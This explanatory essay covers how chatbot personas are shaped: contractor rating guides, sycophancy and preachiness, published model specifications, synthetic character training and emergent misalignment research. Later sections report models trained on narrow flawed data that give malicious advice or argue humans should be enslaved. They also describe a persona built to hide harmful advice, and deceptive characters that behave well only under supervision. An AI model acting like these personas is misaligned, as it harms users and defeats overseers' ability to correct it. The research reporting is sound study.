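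Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they told it secret. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users about this, and the company did not answer. After he published the story, OpenAI pointed him to a help page that says humans may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but where few people were likely to see it. OpenAI then revised its help page about opting out, which still didn't mention human readers.

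OpenAI's setting that allows training on conversations is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Turning it off does not exclude earlier conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who switch the training setting on, and that Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats.

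The default affects the chatbot's character as well as users' privacy. Lily's contractors rate replies to the problems that people on consumer plans bring to ChatGPT, including ones they would normally take to a therapist or a friend. Companies and universities whose accounts are excluded will still get a chatbot whose manner comes partly from those conversations.

### "Preachy" as a fault

In 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked project documents from Google and Meta that dealt with "preachy" replies. Meta also tracked preachiness in its character models, where the term meant moralising or lecturing the user.

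Most people can recognize a preachy reply, but preachiness is hard to define by wording alone. If a user asks how many units of alcohol are in a bottle of wine, a chatbot that answers "About ten" and adds a paragraph on the dangers of drinking is lecturing someone who may be filling in a form. If the user had first said, "I've finished a bottle every night since I failed my exam," the same paragraph could be the most useful part of the reply.

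A guideline that penalises all warnings would remove justified warnings as well as unjustified ones. Workers therefore need a way to tell when a warning is justified, perhaps a rule that it must respond to something the user has said. They can apply this rule only if they read the earlier conversation, which a tight time limit discourages.

The instruction is also in tension with the one on sycophancy. A chatbot can usually avoid sounding preachy by never challenging anybody, and avoid flattery by correcting every false belief. If workers penalise only one of these faults in a given month, the persona will probably drift towards the other.

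### Documents for workers and documents for models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also publish long statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 to guide its researchers and the people who label its data. A commenter on *the void*, an essay discussed below, points out that OpenAI planned to explore how far its models could learn directly from the Spec. The company has since trained some models to reason about the wording of its safety policies before they answer.

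Anthropic wrote its constitution, published in January 2026, mainly for Claude itself. This approach first became visible in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document that was not in its system prompt and seemed to have entered the model during training (Willison, 2026). Anthropic has models write and judge training examples using the constitution, so the text can influence Claude without a worker having to interpret every line.

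| Text | Main readers | How it affects the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Project Lily's guides | Contractors | Through their ratings and critiques |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Researchers, workers and, in part, models | Through guidelines, evaluations and training |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude, and models that write or judge its training data | Through training on the text and on examples based on it |
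| A character description | The character model | The model reads it during the conversation |

The division isn't absolute, since Anthropic also uses human review. The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution agree on much, including the rejection of sycophancy. Anthropic adds that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Meta's main measures for its characters, the breadth and depth of use, don't include this condition.

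They differ more in how they handle human-like claims. Lily's contractors get a list of phrases that ChatGPT is and isn't allowed to use. Anthropic's constitution permits Claude to play a human character but not to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. A rater can apply the list quickly and consistently. The constitution's rule covers more situations, but whoever applies it has to decide whether a user who asks "Are you real?" is sincere or still role-playing.

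A public statement of how a chatbot should behave has no effect on its persona unless training enforces it. OpenAI added a section against sycophancy to the Model Spec in February 2025, two months before it released the update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic. The training signals had rewarded something else. Outsiders can read the Model Spec and check ChatGPT against it, but they still depend on leaks to find out what raters were told to reward.

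### "The void"

All these documents describe how an assistant should behave, but even a detailed description of behaviour can leave the character vague. In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argued that the assistant began as such a vague character and that language models had to supply the missing details.

A base model can write convincingly as a tired nurse because its pre-training corpus contains many examples of nurses and of tired people. When developers first wanted a base model to continue a conversation with a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the corpus contained robots from science fiction but no record of the assistant the model was supposed to imitate.

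The first descriptions of the assistant were very short. By 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-2, were setting up conversations with "an advanced AI who is friendly and very helpful". Developers later asked for an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. These words give some idea of how the assistant should treat a user, but not of why it wants to help, what it enjoys or how it responds to a joke.

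A commenter compared the model to a writer who has to play a "xyzzy", an alien from the planet xyzzorbia. The writer learns about the planet's climate, how xyzzys evolved and what they commonly say. When somebody asks the xyzzy about its favourite video game, or teases it for being a silly old xyzzy, the writer has to make something up and then build on it.

The assistant's knowledge of its own nature adds to the problem. If it is "a language model that predicts text", it should answer a personal question with whatever text the assistant would be likely to produce. But that assistant is also a language model that predicts text, so the description is circular and doesn't specify any character.

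The details that models made up then affected later models. People posted conversations with chatbots, complained about them and wrote stories in which chatbots turned against humanity. This material entered the training data for later models, which could infer what an AI assistant was like from other AI assistants and from people's fears about them. In a comment under *the void*, nostalgebraist concluded that most or all of the noticeable qualities of existing assistants came from early choices by people, often thoughtless ones, or from models filling in what people had left out.

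Most of the known rules for Lily concern faults, such as flattery, emojis and claims to have been a chef. Many different characters would avoid all of these, from a kind doctor to a cautious official who dislikes the public. The ratings can make the model less likely to gush, but they don't determine which of these characters it adopts unless contractors also reward signs of a particular one.

Nostalgebraist suggested describing a full character and basing training mainly on that description, without separately training the model to be helpful or harmless. Refusals would then follow from who the character is, and users could predict them. Nostalgebraist also suggested that the character should know it is an AI persona that people designed, but should not think of itself as a text predictor.

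### Replies to the essay

One reply is that people are underspecified too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, noted in the discussion that being "Richard" does not tell him what to think of an essay. He consults a few things he believes about himself, such as that he is polite and seeks the truth, and constructs an answer that fits. *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) makes a similar point with the examples of improvisers and people who speak differently with different groups.

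The comparison makes the assistant seem less strange, but the practical problem remains. Another commenter objected that people build their characters around needs that exist before any description of the character. A hungry person who believes he is generous still has to decide whether to share his lunch. If a language model has no comparable needs, its character has to come entirely from the text it learned from and the training it received.

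Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but thought it overstated the influence of public discussion about dangerous AI. He imagined a model with only two possible personas, one good and one bad. More writing about misbehaving AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so two bits would turn even odds into four to one. Post-training shifts them far more, so in his view it determines which persona the model adopts.

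This works if post-training can separate the two personas. A different commenter pointed out in the discussion of *the void* that many characters, including deceptive ones, would behave equally well during training. A worker who rates a polite reply cannot see whether the model has learned a character that cares about the user or one that behaves well only under supervision. When the characters give the same replies, the ratings do not separate them, and earlier text may still affect which one the model learns.

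Participants also disagreed about what causes sycophancy. One attributed it to RL and saw no need to bring in a blank character. Others cited experiments in which models were sycophantic before RL and changed little afterwards, but conceded that companies had since begun to train harder on user approval. Both explanations could be right if a model with no firm opinions is easier to push towards the user's.

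### What later specifications changed

Chris Leong replied to nostalgebraist that the void in the assistant's character had become smaller because developers now write detailed specifications. The clearest example, Anthropic's constitution, gives Claude values, reasons for them and an account of its situation, which provides much of the full character that nostalgebraist's essay called for. Anthropic also lists nostalgebraist among the forerunners of its persona selection model, the theory that post-training selects a character the model can already play.

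According to *llms roleplay characters*, the other major developers have put essentially no effort into making the assistant a coherent character. This seems too harsh on OpenAI, given the length of its Model Spec and the money it spends on Lily. But much of that effort goes into how ChatGPT should act in particular situations, and a developer can write many such rules without defining a coherent character.

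A fuller description of the character doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will match it either. An Anthropic study quoted by Willison found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic's written position on flattery is the same whatever the topic. It seems to have less effect on questions with no agreed answer, although the reason isn't clear from the figures.

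In a follow-up post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist wrote that assistants felt less coherent as they became more capable. This is one person's impression. Longer specifications alone seem unlikely to have this effect, but models now also train heavily on code and mathematics, where nobody rates their character.

One commenter proposed testing this more directly by training a base model to be a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, and rewarding replies that fit everything he wrote. Lincoln's character was coherent before anybody described it. If the model lacked the inconsistencies of ordinary assistants, those inconsistencies would probably be caused by a thin description of the assistant's character. Nostalgebraist had once trained a chatbot on the posts of a single blog, but that experiment used early models such as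 GPT-2 and was too weak and too mixed to answer the question.

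## Character data written by models

A developer with a written description of a character can give it to a language model instead of workers and have the model write the training conversations. Developers call such text synthetic data.

Synthetic data is much cheaper than paid role-play because a model can write both sides of a conversation for the cost of the computing power. It can also cover far more characters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenCharacter* that a model learns to play unfamiliar characters from contrasting examples of many others, more than people could practically write.

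Another reason to have a model write character data is consistency. Ten workers who take turns playing Bea Holloway, the blunt coach, will probably each give her a different childhood. *Operation Veja* (Liu, Kumdam and colleagues, 2026) argues for human writers but reports jarring inconsistencies in dialogue that writers had contributed.

### How Claude 3 got its character

Claude 3 was the first model to which Anthropic applied what it calls character training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) explains that researchers began with a list of traits written in the first person. One was about telling people the truth even if they would rather hear something else. Another was about being warm with users while making clear that an AI can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them. The rest of the process ran as follows:

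1. Claude wrote messages that a user might send and that would bring out a particular trait. For honesty, one might be "I only failed my exam because the examiner hates me, right?"
2. Claude then saw the traits and wrote several replies to each message.
3. It ranked its own replies by how well they fitted the traits.
4. Anthropic trained a preference model, another name for a reward model, on these rankings and used it to train Claude.

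No worker wrote or rated a reply, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour and adjusted the list.

Anthropic's researchers mostly chose broad traits for Claude over specific opinions. For political and moral questions, they considered having Claude adopt each user's views, but decided that this would be pandering. They thought a middle position would still impose one set of views, and claiming to have no views would make Claude seem more objective than it is. They decided to train it to be open about its leanings and curious about other people's.

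Anthropic gave no measurements of how well this worked. It reported that many people found Claude 3 more engaging, and it thought character training might be part of the reason. But it added that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait.

The exact procedure is still not public, as *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* points out. According to the newsletter Big Technology, Anthropic asks people to write both the messages and the replies. Anthropic's own description includes only the method without human writers, but the company may have used both at different times.

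### Eleven personas for three open models

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a version of the method that anyone can run. They trained three small, openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to adopt 11 personas. These included a humorous assistant, a timid one that keeps apologising, a sycophantic one, a "loving" one, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths for the good of humanity, and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice in helpful-sounding replies.

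For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous assistant begins, "I am not afraid to gently tease". They also wrote several user messages for each statement, and a larger Llama model expanded these into a longer and more varied list.

The next step was direct preference optimization (DPO). A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the constitution and answered the messages in character. The small model answered the same messages without the constitution. If the message is "I failed my exam", the teacher in the nonchalant character might write "Happens. When's the resit?" while the small model offers seven study strategies. The method treats the teacher's reply as the better one without anyone comparing the two.

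The small model then answered ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. Two copies with the same persona also held 2,000 conversations with each other. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Two sarcastic copies discussed in great detail what happens when paint dries. SFT on these 12,000 texts was meant to teach the model details of its character that the constitution had left out.

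To find out what had changed, Maiya and colleagues offered each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without naming it. GLM 4.5 Air then judged from the reply which trait the model had chosen. From 25,000 replies, the researchers ranked about 150 traits using a method like chess ratings. Before training, the three models favoured rather different traits, with Gemma tending to be excitable and Qwen methodical. The average correlation between their rankings, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training for the loving persona. Training also suppressed the opposites of the desired traits, such as arrogance, although the constitutions described only the desired ones.

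The researchers also tried to break the personas, for example by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. They then used a separate program to predict which persona had written each reply. Personas set only by a system prompt often reverted to the generic helpful assistant. Activation steering, which pushes a network's internal activity towards a trait as it writes, held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. On average, the trained personas held up best.

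In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the second reply. The first two rows of the table show how well the program recognised the persona in the second reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The last two rows show how often GLM 4.5 Air rated the trained model's replies more coherent than the alternative.

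| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognised after the full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a prompted persona | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than a steered persona | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The model's writing about itself therefore seems to have helped the persona persist. The coherence results are weaker evidence, because the judge was also the teacher and may have rated replies higher when they resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and recommend human raters. The three models also shared a teacher as well as a constitution, so some of their convergence may reflect GLM's influence.

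Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss of general ability, except in the misaligned persona, whose constitution calls for misleading answers. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with the flourishing one, which is supposed to tell hard truths. Both drops are too large to be explained by chance.

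### Twenty thousand invented characters

Maiya and colleagues gave each model one permanent persona. A character model instead has to play any character described to it. *OpenCharacter* tries to teach this skill using a very large number of characters.

The researchers, who worked for the Chinese technology company Tencent, started with a public collection of one-sentence descriptions of people. They used GPT-4o to expand about 20,000 of these into profiles with a name, age, birthplace, appearance, history and personality. For example, a description of a writer who documents a pioneer's work became a profile of Eleanor Whitfield, 42, from Portland, who wears rectangular glasses and has a deep respect for history. The researchers then took about 102,000 questions and instructions from existing datasets and assigned three random characters to each, which gave roughly 306,000 training examples.

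The researchers compared two ways of writing the replies. In rewriting, a model takes an existing answer and puts it into the character's voice. In generation, it is given only the question and the character's profile. When a user asks whether brain cells can move long distances, the rewritten answer for a character named Eleanor keeps the original's references to studies of migrating cells. Her generated answer is that neurons don't migrate long distances. Both answers sound like Eleanor, but they would give the user different ideas about the brain.

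With the same questions and the same model writing the replies, generation nevertheless led to a much higher average score on a shortened role-play test, 4.66 out of 5 compared with 4.37 for rewriting. The researchers attribute rewriting's lower score to the mediocre quality of many original answers. They still recommend rewriting for games and fiction, where a character must stick to the facts of an invented world.

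The full test, PersonaGym, puts 10,000 questions to 200 characters, and GPT-4o marks the answers. The best-known result is that the small OpenCharacter model matched GPT-4o:

| Model | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, the starting model | 4.45 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.48 |
| OpenCharacter 8B | 4.52 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 4.53 |
| Llama 3 70B, which wrote the training replies | 4.58 |

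The starting model already scored within a tenth of a point of GPT-4o, and training added only 0.07. The trained model still scored below the model that wrote its training data. Almost all of the gain came from two of the five measures, speech habits and the avoidance of toxic replies. The score for consistency with the character fell slightly, from 4.54 to 4.51.

### Dialogue from novels

Novelists have already written a great deal of dialogue for distinctive characters, and *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 29,798 conversations involving 17,966 characters from 771 well-known books. The model Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the conversations, summarised the plots and wrote a profile of each character. Every spoken line comes from the book, but the data is partly synthetic because Claude could infer actions and thoughts that the novelist had not stated.

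The researchers trained a small and a large Llama model on these scenes. To test a model, they had it play everyone in a scene for up to 20 turns. GPT-4o then compared the result with the book and graded the severity of each flaw from 1 to 5. Each scene started with 100 points and lost five for every point of severity, with an adjustment for length. Half the test scenes came from books they had kept out of the training data.

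With GPT-4o as the judge, the large CoSER model averaged 59.1, compared with 55.5 for the Llama model it was based on and 60.0 for GPT-4o itself. Three people, who scored 20 scenes each on a ten-point scale, rated CoSER higher than GPT-4o, at 6.8 to 5.0. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o favoured its own style. Only one person scored each scene, but the difference is large.

Model judges often make mistakes at a more basic task, identifying which character is speaking. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested them on dialogue from novels, scripts and videos. The best models were right about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. A model that mixes up the speakers can't reliably judge whether each of them stayed in character.

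A scene in *ACTOR* (2026) illustrates the benefit of CoSER's training. Two characters are looking at a model of a dome. With a small Qwen model, both characters soon described almost the same handshake instead of discussing the design. With the small CoSER model, one of them asked about the dome's shape, though the conversation soon turned to general reassurance.

Liu and colleagues argue that a character model most needs to learn how a character's thoughts and memories shape what she says, and that dialogue from novels leaves this out. Before a guarded scientist makes a joke, she may consider whether she knows the other person well enough, but the dialogue contains only the joke. Novels also tend to convey a character's past through narration, so characters seldom draw on a memory to answer a question in the dialogue. A model trained on that dialogue may therefore fail to use the backstory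 in a character description.

In CoSER, leaving characters' thoughts out of the training data lowered the large model's score from 59.1 to 56.0 and the small model's from 56.5 to 54.3. Including thoughts seems to help, but Claude supplied some of them, so the models may partly have learned Claude's idea of what people in novels think. *Thinking in Character* (2025) goes further and trains role-play models to reason in a style that suits the character before they reply. It takes this reasoning ability from general reasoning models, so here too a model supplies the character's thoughts.

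CoSER records what each character has lived through. Models did better in tests when they could look up these experiences, but looking up passages from the novel barely helped.

### Human and synthetic dialogue compared

Liu and colleagues are equally critical of fully synthetic dialogue. The scientist in their example wants to share her knowledge but also to seem professional and guarded. They argue that current models can't balance these aims and make her either rude or far too open, and that a model trained on such dialogue will have the same fault. This seems too strict, because a developer can keep only the best of many generated replies, as Meta did, though a person or a model has to pick them out.

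To support its argument, the paper compared human and synthetic conversations with Makise Kurisu, a neuroscientist from the series *Steins;Gate*. Fifteen people wrote conversations using a ten-day timeline and a detailed profile of her values, experiences, judgements and abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the timeline to write conversations between Kurisu and 20 users. Another Gemini model compared 100 random pairs without being told which version was human. It rated the human version better in 43 pairs and the synthetic version better in 28, with 29 ties.

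Liu and colleagues call this a significant win but report no statistical test. If the two sets were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 43 to 28 would occur about one time in ten. The prompt they published also asks the judge to choose A or B, so it is unclear where the ties came from. The writers had the detailed profile and Gemini apparently did not, which could explain the difference by itself. Liu and colleagues admit they cannot separate the effect of human authorship from that of the profile. In one pair, the judge rejected the synthetic conversation because Kurisu isn't known to speak Chinese, a mistake any editor could have caught. Liu and colleagues also did not train a model on either set.

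In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) used a scripted negotiation exercise from a training company. A small Llama model, trained on 90 such scripts, wrote an alternative to each of the character's 23 replies. Thirty-eight participants then compared the replies, each seeing about half the exercise. Most preferred the human reply at 20 of the 23 points, and the model's reply was more popular at the other three. The share who preferred the model's reply ranged from 5% to 68%.

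The same participants also rated each reply separately. Average ratings for overall quality did not differ significantly between the model's replies and the human writer's, and the model made better use of the background information. But the model's ratings fell as the conversation went on, while the human writer's rose. The set-up favoured the human writer to some extent, because the user's lines came from the original script and followed naturally from the human replies. Like the Kurisu comparison, the study compares pieces of writing, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from them.

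CoSER also tests Higgs, a large role-play model trained on synthetic dialogue. Higgs scored 54.7, well below the CoSER model's 59.1 and slightly below an ordinary Llama model. CoSER presents this as evidence for training on authentic dialogue. However, Higgs started from an older version of Llama, and its training differed in other ways too.

Material from real conversations doesn't always help either. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) trained two small models on social media posts and dialogues labelled by personality, and three model judges rated them no better at playing personalities than before. The paper recommends choosing higher-quality data that is closer to the task.

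None of these comparisons is decisive. A convincing experiment would train two copies of one model on equal amounts of dialogue for the same characters, with one copy learning from dialogue written by people and the other from dialogue written by a model. People would then judge long conversations with both copies. Researchers would also need to check the human-written dialogue, since some paid workers secretly submit AI-written text.

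### What people still do

In all of these projects, people decided the character. Maiya and colleagues wrote the constitutions by hand and revised them after testing early models. Their ranking of traits showed, for example, that the flourishing persona showed more concern for ethics and was less sycophantic than the loving one. Someone who wanted a kind but frank assistant could use such results to decide which words in a constitution to change. Interconnects' *Character training* describes Anthropic's process as relying heavily on synthetic data but needing "an artist's touch".

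People also have to notice when the data is repetitive. If a model writes 1,000 biographies of itself, many will have the same structure and favourite phrases. Maiya and colleagues found that conversations between two copies of the model were far more varied, and that including them led to better writing after training. Lambert (2026), in lecture slides that accompany the RLHF Book, mentions software that removes common phrases such as "Certainly" from training data, though a person usually has to spot the phrases first. He also notes that character training was still largely unexplored in public research in mid-2026, so most of the know-how remains inside companies.

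Anthropic has reported that repeatedly revising the replies in its training data led to consistent and surprising improvements. It also found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough. Teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others worked better, and so did richer descriptions of its character. Combining these with demonstrations seemed to work best. This makes the people who write the description more important.

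### The writer's habits return

A worker's verbal habit, such as calling everyone "love", can affect the characters that worker plays, but a model's habits can affect every character at once if it writes all the data. An early example was GPT-4's overly formal Chinese in Zhou and colleagues' data.

OpenCharacter's experiments measure the effect, although the researchers don't present them that way. They had GPT-4o and the large Llama model write replies to the same questions, then trained small Llama models on one set or the other. The table gives the scores on the shortened test for speech habits, or how well a reply matches the way the character should talk. GPT-4o itself scored 3.69 and the large Llama model 4.38.

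| Small model before training | Score before training | After GPT-4o's replies | After the large Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | not reported | 3.68 | 4.18 |
| Chatbot version | 4.05 | 3.89 | 4.31 |

The base model trained on GPT-4o's replies scored almost exactly the same as GPT-4o. The chatbot version was already better than GPT-4o at speaking in character, and training on those replies made it worse. A developer who uses the most capable model available to write training data may therefore get flatter characters than they would from a weaker model that is better at speaking in character.

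Some habits may also pass from model to model without appearing in the text. Maiya and colleagues cite earlier research in which persona traits spread through seemingly unrelated training text when the model that wrote it and the model trained on it came from the same pre-trained model. A developer could therefore remove every stock phrase from a synthetic dataset and still pass on traits that nobody chose. Maiya and colleagues had this research in mind when they trained each model on its own writing.

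## How training examples change a model's persona

Training examples affect a chatbot's behaviour on subjects they never mention. InstructGPT's training prompts were far too few to cover everything users might bring up, yet the model's manner changed generally. Bad examples can have similarly broad effects, and researchers have learned most from those because it is easier to notice a model recommending bank robbery after training on bad car maintenance advice than a model becoming slightly warmer.

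### Selecting a character or building habits

According to the persona selection model, post-training selects a character that the language model learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues therefore predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that message. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character. For instance, if workers' replies comfort students before offering a plan, the replies are evidence of a kind and practical character. The language model learned a lot about such people in pre-training, so it can also answer a message about a broken boiler as one of them would.

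In a stronger version of the theory, training works like weighing evidence. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a careful assistant over a reckless one, and each bad reply in the training data is twice as likely to come from the reckless one. Ten such replies shift the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the two about equally likely. After 20, the odds favour the reckless one by about 1,000 to 1. A few thousand consistent examples would be more than enough to reverse the odds. These numbers are invented and exaggerate the speed, because real training changes the parameters gradually and similar examples repeat much of the same evidence. Marks and colleagues think the strong version goes somewhat too far.

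The rival explanation is that training builds many separate habits. On this view, a model trained on 2,000 comforting replies to students learns a new way of answering students, which carries over to other messages only if they are similar. Some research supports this explanation. Small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch, and researchers have found internal features that exist only in post-trained models. These made up less than 1% of the features in one study, but many relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions, which are part of its persona.

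Other experiments are hard to explain by habits alone. Marks and colleagues describe one in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also wrote that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the 19th century might have.

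The two explanations can also be combined. Marks and colleagues imagine a chatbot trained to keep users engaged, which learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's interest. Each character would be familiar from pre-training, but the switching would be new, and none of the characters would aim to keep users engaged. A commenter on their post suggested that large amounts of reinforcement learning might distort the existing persona instead of switching to another one.

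### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The finished model wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that humans should be enslaved. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for this broadly harmful behaviour produced by training on narrow bad examples.

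In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this happened only with code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers trained each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer, then tested it with 44 prompts, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world.

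Copies trained on wrong answers in any field gave malicious, illegal or unethical replies, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly worse effect than obviously wrong ones, and people checking training data are also more likely to miss them.

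The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, with another model rewarding it for wrong answers. o3-mini became misaligned too, although it had no bad replies to imitate, only scores for its own. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona". The effect therefore doesn't depend on copying the wording of bad examples, which fits the selection theory well.

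Models trained on code became mildly misaligned when 75% of the answers were insecure, but for health advice, 25% harmful answers were enough. If training simply weighed good examples against bad ones, each bad health answer would have to count as much as at least three good ones. The model may instead settle on a character who usually gives sound advice but occasionally dangerous advice, since this fits the mixture better than either extreme.

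Wang and colleagues also reversed the change quickly. They took a model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 training steps of four correct examples each. After retraining on secure code, only 0.1% of its test replies were still misaligned, compared with 0.5% after retraining on sound health advice. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Its general character had recovered but part of the coding habit remained, so each explanation seems to account for part of the result.

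Misalignment also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a test question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer afterwards. None of the alternative training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model's broader behaviour clearly better.

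Sometimes a small change to the prompt prevents the problem. In inoculation prompting, the training data keeps the same insecure code, but the user's message explicitly asks for it. The model learns from this data without becoming broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. A villain's lines written by a worker are a similar case if the training example includes the character description. A developer who removes the description to save space may teach the model to talk like the villain in its ordinary persona.

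### What changes inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To interpret them, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into features. Each feature tends to be active for a recognisable kind of text, such as sarcasm or a dispute between characters.

Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful training and selected 1,000 candidates that had become more active. They then steered the original GPT-4o by adding each feature in turn to its activations. Ten had a particularly strong effect on misalignment.

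The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Adding it to an ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Several other features concern sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of sarcastic advice. A model trained on terrible advice may therefore adopt the persona of a villain, or of a comedian who gives such advice as a joke.

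The researchers had trained the autoencoder on the base model, so these features existed before any post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that directions for particular traits, taken from early stages of pre-training, could still steer the finished chatbot in OLMo 3, an openly available model. It concluded that post-training mostly adjusts how strongly the model expresses each trait, and that much of the suppression of traits happens during DPO.

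This is good evidence that the traits come from pre-training, but weaker evidence that post-training only selects among them, because no single feature explained the behaviour of any of Wang and colleagues' models. The models trained on insecure code talked more about control and invading people's privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to harm users with further bad advice.

### Does text written by people have the same effect?

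Language models wrote the bad examples in all of these experiments. Two groups have tested whether human writing has the same effect, which matters for companies that buy text from workers.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed computer code from public projects, poor answers to mathematics questions, and a collection of faulty questions and answers on various topics. They also trained it on sound material of the same kinds for comparison. After only five to ten training steps, some models became incoherent and misaligned. But when the researchers set a limit on incoherence, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned for every dataset. The flawed data had only slightly worse effects than the sound data, and not consistently, and it did not strongly activate the toxic persona feature.

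Training on four of the human datasets caused less incoherence and misalignment after GPT-4o had lightly reworded them. Many of the edits were barely noticeable. The researchers suspect that much of the damage came from forcing the model to imitate text unlike its own. Another reason may be that honest mistakes and deliberate ones are evidence of different kinds of people. Someone who gets a sum wrong is probably bad at maths, whereas the model that wrote the synthetic data was told to mislead.

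One exception was a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which already gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test prompts, including suggestions of suicide to people who had asked about ordinary problems. Training it on harmless human text raised its rate of misaligned answers as much as threefold, mostly in the areas where it had already given them. Even good data written by workers can therefore worsen a flaw that a model already has.

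In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used harmful advice written by Claude to make four openly available models misaligned, then identified the features responsible. They searched a million web pages for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination, but also political blogs and ironic criticism. They turned the 1,000 most promising pages into training examples by having a model write a suitable user message for each. In one version, GPT-4o mini removed clutter from the page but kept the original writer's content and tone. In another, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

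The table shows the results for the largest of the models, Gemma 3 27B, at the same training speed.

| Training text | Misaligned replies | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sound medical advice written by Claude | 0% | 1.3% |
| Harmful medical advice written by Claude | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| Web pages in the original writers' words | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New questions and answers based on those pages | 10.4% | 9.6% |

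New questions and answers based on random web pages produced 4.0% misaligned replies, so the subject matter contributed to the 10.4% rate. But training on the original human-written text about the same subject matter had little effect. Vetter and colleagues can't tell whether the format or the model's phrasing made the difference, because a tidied blog post is still an odd answer to a user's message. They know of no case in which training on human-written data has produced emergent misalignment.

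Neither group trained a model on conversations in which paid workers played characters. Unlike the web pages, this role-play has the format of a conversation, and it can include deliberate cruelty, which was mostly absent from Wang and colleagues' flawed answers. The selection theory would still predict a harmful effect if workers wrote malicious replies as the assistant, but these experiments do not show how many such replies it would take.

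### Scoring text before training

If a few thousand examples can change a model's character, a developer will want to know in which direction before training on them. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2025, based on what they call persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can find this direction from nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary language. The calculation works as follows:

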